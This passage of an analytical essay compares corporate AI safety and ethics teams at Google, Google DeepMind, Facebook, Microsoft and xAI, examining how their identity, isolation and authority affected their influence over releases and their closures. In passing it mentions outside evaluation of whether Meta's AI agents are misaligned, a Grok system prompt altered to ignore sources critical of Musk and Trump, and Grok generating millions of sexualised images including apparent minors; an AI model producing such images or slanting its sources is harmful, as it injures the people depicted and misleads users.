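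More than 2,600 Google employees signed a letter supporting Gebru, so many of her colleagues didn't see her as an outsider. But the argument that a distinct identity weakens a team's influence is about how decision-makers see the team, because a few executives can overrule a team that is popular with engineers.

Google kept the Ethical AI team. The day before it dismissed Mitchell, it announced that a new centre under another executive, Marian Croak, would oversee the team and coordinate research on fairness and bias across ten groups. This formally gave the work higher standing and more contact with the rest of Google. The team's headcount would have hardly changed, but the team had lost both of its leaders in three months.

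The dispute was about research and staff, and neither side described it as a disagreement over launching a particular product, so it is weak evidence about release decisions. It may still have affected those decisions indirectly, if other researchers concluded that criticising the company's models was bad for their careers.

### Google DeepMind's responsibility staff

In April 2024 Google moved the responsible AI teams in its research division to Google DeepMind to bring them closer to where the company builds its models, according to Google's *Building for our AI future*. Other responsibility teams had gone to the central trust and safety department. Wired's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* reports that in one of these transfers Google sent 90% of a responsible innovation team of about 30 people to trust and safety and left the rest in place. The team's founder, Jen Gennai, had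 just left her role.

In August 2026 Google went in the opposite direction, announcing that it would transfer Google DeepMind's AI responsibility team, about 90 people, to global affairs, which handles lobbying and public policy. The team's tests bear directly on model releases. According to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, the team tests whether models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and studies how chatbots affect their users psychologically.

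Members told their managers that the move would weaken their independence and make it harder to see what the teams working on Gemini, Google's main family of models, were building. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reports a further concern that members might no longer be able to spot cybersecurity threats in new models.

The complaint about access is easy to understand, since Google had argued in 2024 that responsibility staff should sit close to the models. The complaint about independence is less obvious, because global affairs doesn't build Gemini and the testers would no longer report to people who want to finish it on time. After the Columbia disaster, NASA's investigators recommended this kind of separation from the schedule. However, global affairs lobbies governments, so the testers' new managers would have their own reasons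 to dislike a finding that a model could help a terrorist.

Some members asked to move to research groups. If Google lets the most technical people transfer, those who remain may be more interested in policy than in testing, which would change the team's character even if no one's views changed.

A few weeks earlier, the laboratory's co-founder, Demis Hassabis, had stepped down as chief executive to become chairman, and Koray Kavukcuoglu had replaced him. Kavukcuoglu said that the mission to build AI responsibly would stay the same, but that the laboratory had to work with "absolute intention and velocity", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Staff in London wondered whether Google was completing a shift of power to its Californian headquarters, Fortune (2026) reports. Hassabis wrote in Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that he would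 advise the new leaders and work on AGI strategy. He was therefore no longer running the laboratory when he agreed in September that AI companies should slow down.

Google had planned to release Gemini 3.5 Pro in June but was still working on it in July, mainly because it wasn't good enough at coding, according to Reuters' *Google Gemini launch delayed as tech falls short of internal goals*. No one has reported that safety played a part. But the delay shows that Google can release a flagship model late, despite strong competition, and survive the embarrassment. That makes it harder for an executive to tell a safety team that a delay is out of the question.

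Google was more cautious with the other launch, Gemini 4 Argon, then its most powerful model. On September 30 it said it would withhold the model from the public for the time being, AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports. It would voluntarily give the American government access first and collect testers' comments before a wider release. Kavukcuoglu wrote that deploying capabilities at this level safely required a gradual approach, according to 24ur's Slovenian report *Prepameten model umetne inteligence*.

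Google DeepMind has internal project review councils, testers and alignment researchers. Any of them might have asked for the restriction, but the news accounts credit none of them, and there were other reasons for caution. Anthropic had already restricted Claude Mythos in a similar way. The day before Google's announcement, Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of its parent company, had also signed voluntary safety commitments with President Trump and other AI executives, so launching a model that might help people hack banks would have looked terrible.

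### Facebook's oath

The civic integrity team at Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, worked on elections and harmful political content and had unusually explicit norms. Its members subscribed to an informal oath to "serve the people's interest first, not Facebook's," according to five former employees who spoke to Time. Members also pledged to understand Facebook's impact on the world, keep people safe and defuse angry polarisation. Samidh Chakrabarti, who led the team, regularly referred to the oath as a set of guiding principles.

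Most employees who belong to both a team and a company can avoid deciding which matters more, because the two rarely conflict. Members who took the oath decided in advance. It gave them a standard by which they could judge a profitable decision to be wrong, and in Packer's model of dissent, people need such a standard before they challenge their group's norms. Taking the oath didn't require them to dislike Facebook, and they could reasonably believe that serving the public would help the company in the long run.

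Time asked whether Facebook's executives shared the team's values, including putting the public first. A spokesperson replied that everyone at the company was committed to understanding its impact, keeping people safe and reducing polarisation. The reply covered three of the four promises in the team's oath but omitted the promise to put the public first.

Heath's *Facebook Splits Up Unit At Center of Contested Election Decisions* reports that the unit's staff had been at the centre of disputed decisions about posts by politicians such as Trump. Elsewhere in the company, people who wanted stricter moderation often met resistance from the policy department under Joel Kaplan, the vice president of global public policy. BuzzFeed News found, based on internal documents and interviews with 14 current and former employees, that this department had obstructed moderation decisions, held up product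 launches and intervened on behalf of prominent conservatives who broke Facebook's rules. Two former employees said that a "more nuanced policy" from Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, delayed the removal of right-wing militant groups.

Kaplan's department had to maintain good relations with politicians, so it had a reason to object when moderators penalized them. Google's testers may face a milder version of this conflict in global affairs, because testing for biological weapons risks is less likely to offend politicians than removing their posts.

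Disappointed former employees and Facebook agree that the team fixed some of the platform's problems despite the friction. This is evidence that a strong separate identity does not always make a team powerless. The team was large, with roughly 300 people by Heath's account, and the 2020 American election gave its work a deadline that everyone at the company understood.

Facebook dispersed the team in December 2020, a month after that election, and Chakrabarti took a leave of absence. Guy Rosen, the vice president for integrity, denied that Facebook had dissolved the team. He said it had integrated the team into a larger one to apply the same methods to other subjects, such as health. OpenAI gave a similar answer about its Preparedness team in 2026.

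One former member of the Facebook team said that the remaining teams had much less power to change things, and that the company was therefore slower to respond when Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol in January 2021. Editor & Publisher's *As midterms loom, elections are no longer top priority for Meta CEO* reported that about 60 people were working mainly on elections by 2022, compared with more than 300 on the election team in 2020. The comparison exaggerates the fall somewhat, because other employees still worked on elections part of the time. The company might also have needed fewer people after the presidential election.

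Several former members thought Facebook's real reason for breaking up the team was that it no longer wanted a group with those priorities to have so much power. One of them, product manager Frances Haugen, copied thousands of pages of internal research and gave them to journalists, Congress and the financial regulator. She told senators that the breakup convinced her to seek help from outside the company. She called it a betrayal of people who had sacrificed a great deal, and spoke of Facebook "dissolving our community".

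As Hornsey and Hogg would expect, Haugen defended the team most publicly after the company had absorbed it into a larger group. But one person's behavior is weak evidence, and most of her roughly 300 colleagues did not leak anything.

The team's norms outlasted the team itself. Chakrabarti joined the board of the Integrity Institute, an organisation for people who do this kind of work at any company (Integrity Institute's *Meet Our Founders*). Its members must affirm an oath of their own, which begins with putting the public interest first (Integrity Institute's *Mission & Vision*). A company that disperses a team can't close a professional association that the team's former members belong to. Outside pressure has sometimes worked at Facebook, too. A case study from Harvard's Shorenstein Center concludes that press coverage, with help from insiders, led to internal changes after Facebook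 failed to enforce its hate speech rules consistently in India.

Meta later closed two more teams. In September 2022, while its profits and share price were falling, it cut the Responsible Innovation team, which looked for ethical problems in its products (Taylor, 2022). In November 2023 it split up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the members to the group that builds generative AI products. Neither team seems to have had anything like the civic integrity team's oath, so Meta apparently also closes teams that don't have a defiant identity.

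Since then Meta has let METR, an outside organization, examine the risk that Meta's AI agents are misaligned, but METR can't delay a launch.

### Microsoft's ethics and society team

Microsoft divided the work between an Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's rules, and an ethics and society team, which helped designers and engineers follow them. A former member of that team told Platformer that people would read the principles and say they didn't know how those applied. The team wrote specific rules where none existed and designed a role-playing game, Judgment Call, in which designers imagined the harm a product might do.

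Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* describes the team's closure. The team had about 30 people in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers. A reorganisation in October 2022 reduced it to seven. In a recorded meeting, John Montgomery, a corporate vice president, explained that the chief executive and chief technology officer were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers very quickly. An employee asked him to reconsider, citing the damage that the company's products had already done to society. Montgomery replied that the pressures remained the same. He promised that the team would continue, but on March 6, 2023, he told its remaining members that it was being eliminated.

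This is unusually direct evidence of motive, because someone recorded Montgomery giving it to the team. He did not complain that members were disloyal or extreme. Members say they generally tried to support product development, and he seems to have believed that their work could continue inside the product teams. In the sepsis experiment with AI agents, telling every coder to look after safety did nothing, which suggests a weakness in that plan. However, Microsoft kept the central office, so it did not leave everything to the product teams.

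The loss can also be exaggerated. Microsoft's *Governing AI* later reported that nearly 350 people worked on responsible AI, and the seven who lost their team would have been 2% of that. They were also a tiny fraction of the 10,000 people Microsoft laid off at the time. But the number of people with "responsible AI" in their job description doesn't measure how many could get a product changed, and the seven believed they were doing work that nobody else at the company did.

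The team's last big dispute was over Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from written descriptions. Members found that a prompt naming an artist and a medium could produce images almost indistinguishable from the artist's own work. In a memo, they warned that complaints from artists could damage Microsoft's brand. Like the ethics staff whom Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed, they presented a moral worry as a business risk. They suggested blocking the names of living artists and building a marketplace that would offer an artist's real work to anyone who searched for the artist's name.

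Employees say Microsoft did neither and launched the tool in its test countries anyway. Microsoft says it changed the tool before the launch to address the memo's concerns. Both accounts could be true if the company made smaller changes than the team asked for. In that case, the team had some influence on a release a few months before it ceased to exist, though its members remember the episode as a defeat.

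### A board that Microsoft went around

Microsoft and OpenAI also set up a joint safety board to review AI systems before release. But Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the board's clearance, according to a summary of a New Yorker investigation by the Indian news outlet Madhyamam. The users didn't know which model they were talking to.

OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test, but the same account says Microsoft did not tell OpenAI's leadership about it at the time. Perhaps OpenAI gave its advice earlier and did not learn that Microsoft had gone ahead, or perhaps the advice came from people below the leadership. Tasha McCauley, a member of OpenAI's board, heard about the test informally after a board meeting at which Sam Altman had not mentioned it. The researcher Jacob Hilton said the incident had been "kind of completely ignored".

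Microsoft first told The New York Times that the tests in India had not used GPT-4. It confirmed only after The New Yorker's investigation that they had.

A joint board has an advantage over an internal team because neither company can abolish it alone. But the board depends on each company to report what it is about to release. NASA's safety staff could in theory stop an operation but rarely did, while in this case the reviewers apparently never got the chance to object. A stronger rule would have required Microsoft's engineers to get something from the board, such as a password or a copy of the model, before they could switch the system on.

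### xAI

For most of 2025, xAI's AI safety team had two or three people, while OpenAI and other competitors had dozens on theirs. This figure comes from *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post report by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin based on documents and more than half a dozen former employees. The team was supposed to prevent major harms, such as people using xAI's chatbot, Grok, to build cyberweapons. A team that small could hardly test one model thoroughly, let alone argue with the departments that wanted to release it.

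Safety staff at X, Musk's social network, repeatedly warned their managers that the AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities, but they struggled to work out which team at xAI to contact. Loyalty or tact couldn't have helped them much when they were so isolated from the people who built the product.

In early December 2025, three senior xAI staff responsible for product safety, AI safety and the model's behaviour announced that they were leaving. That month xAI merged its image-editing tools into X. The nonprofit Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images between December 29 and January 8, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. Musk said he was not aware of any naked images of minors.

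California, Britain and the European Union opened investigations. xAI limited image generation to paying users, said it would block some kinds of image where they were illegal, and began hiring more safety staff. The team had warned of roughly this scandal, but xAI made these changes only after pressure from regulators and the public. Grok's daily downloads rose by 72% compared with December, which an executive who cared only about growth might have taken as a reason to ignore such warnings.

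The most detailed claims about xAI's release decisions come from a lawsuit by Devin Kim, who worked on safety projects at Scale AI before he joined xAI in 2024. xAI promoted him to a leadership post within months. He says his supervisor, co-founder Jimmy Ba, rejected his proposals for safeguards and fired him in September 2025, just before he was to present on AI safety to company leaders (Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026)). He also alleges that Ba tried to misrepresent the model Grok Code 1 to avoid tests that European law required, and that Ba said he would rather release an unsafe model than one that performed badly. According to the complaint, quoted in Mint's *Former xAI engineer claims he was fired for raising safety concerns*, Musk eventually had to intervene.

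These are Kim's allegations, and xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to them. Kim, who now leads the Center for AI Safety, has a financial and professional interest in being believed. If he is right, his promotion gave him a title, but he still depended on one manager to reach anyone more senior. His account would also mean that at least one safety objection at xAI succeeded, because Musk took it up.

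Other former employees describe Musk very differently. By February 2026 half of xAI's twelve founders had left. Musk attributed some of the departures to a reorganisation meant to make the company faster (The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*). One person who had left called safety "a dead org at xAI", and another said Musk was trying to make the model more unhinged because he thought of safety as censorship (Futurism's *Former xAI Staffers Say They Were Burned Out by the Company's Carelessness*). Both accounts of Musk could be true if he wanted tests for weapons and legal problems but saw limits on rude or sexual content as political. The accounts could also differ because he told different people different things in different months.

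An incident from February 2025 suggests that an xAI employee could change Grok's instructions without a second person's approval. Users discovered that someone had told Grok to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, another co-founder, said an employee had made the change without asking anyone, and explained that this person came from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" (Fortune (2025)). But if any employee can make such a change alone, some releases involve no decision that a safety team could influence.

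Government testers may now do some of the work that xAI's safety team was too small to do. In May 2026, xAI, Google and Microsoft backed government testing of advanced models before release, according to UC Today's *The New Standard*.

### Comparing the teams

The table puts the cases side by side. "Unclear" means that public accounts don't settle the question.

| Team | Distinctness | Isolation | Formal authority over releases | Outcome |
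|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Ethical AI, 2020–21 | High, with public criticism of Google | Unclear | None reported | Lost both leaders but continued |
| Google DeepMind's responsibility team, 2026 | Unclear | Probably increasing | Unclear | Moved to global affairs |
| Facebook's civic integrity, 2020 | High, with its own oath | Low | Unclear | Fixed some problems, then dispersed |
| Microsoft's ethics and society, 2022–23 | Moderate | Low at first | None reported | Perhaps changed one product, then closed |
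| Microsoft and OpenAI's joint board | Unclear | Microsoft bypassed it | Review before release | Did not approve the Indian test |
| xAI's safety team, 2025 | Unclear | Unclear, but very small | Unclear | Leaders left, hiring after a scandal |

Companies have also closed safety teams that seem less distinctive. Microsoft closed a fairly cooperative team, and Meta closed two that had no known oath. Companies also close teams that have nothing to do with safety. For example, SpaceX's AI group laid off around 60 people who worked on Grok's image and video generator, most of the team behind it, according to The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*.

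Journalists are also much more likely to hear about some teams than others. Suppose large companies have 50 safety teams with a strong identity and 50 without one, and close ten of each. If angry former members tell reporters about eight of the closures in the first group, but only two in the second become public, then eight of the ten closures readers hear about will involve a team with a strong identity. Identity would look like the main cause of closure even though it made no difference.

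Successes are even less visible. When a Google tester persuades an engineer to fix a fault, for example, the two may not think of it as a dispute.

Conflict can also create a group identity that later seems to have caused the conflict. Former Facebook employees told Time about their oath after the company had broken up their team, and that shared loss may have led them to remember being more united than they were. Messages written during that period would be needed to establish whether the oath came before the quarrels.

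How long a safety team survives is a poor measure of its influence. Facebook disbanded its civic integrity team, but the team had already changed the platform. A team might also last for decades because it never objects to anything.

Google's reorganisation may eventually provide better evidence than any of the closures, because many of the same people will be running similar tests from a different department. Google could compare how often their findings changed a Gemini release before and after the move, though it would have to account for Google DeepMind getting a new chief executive in the same month.
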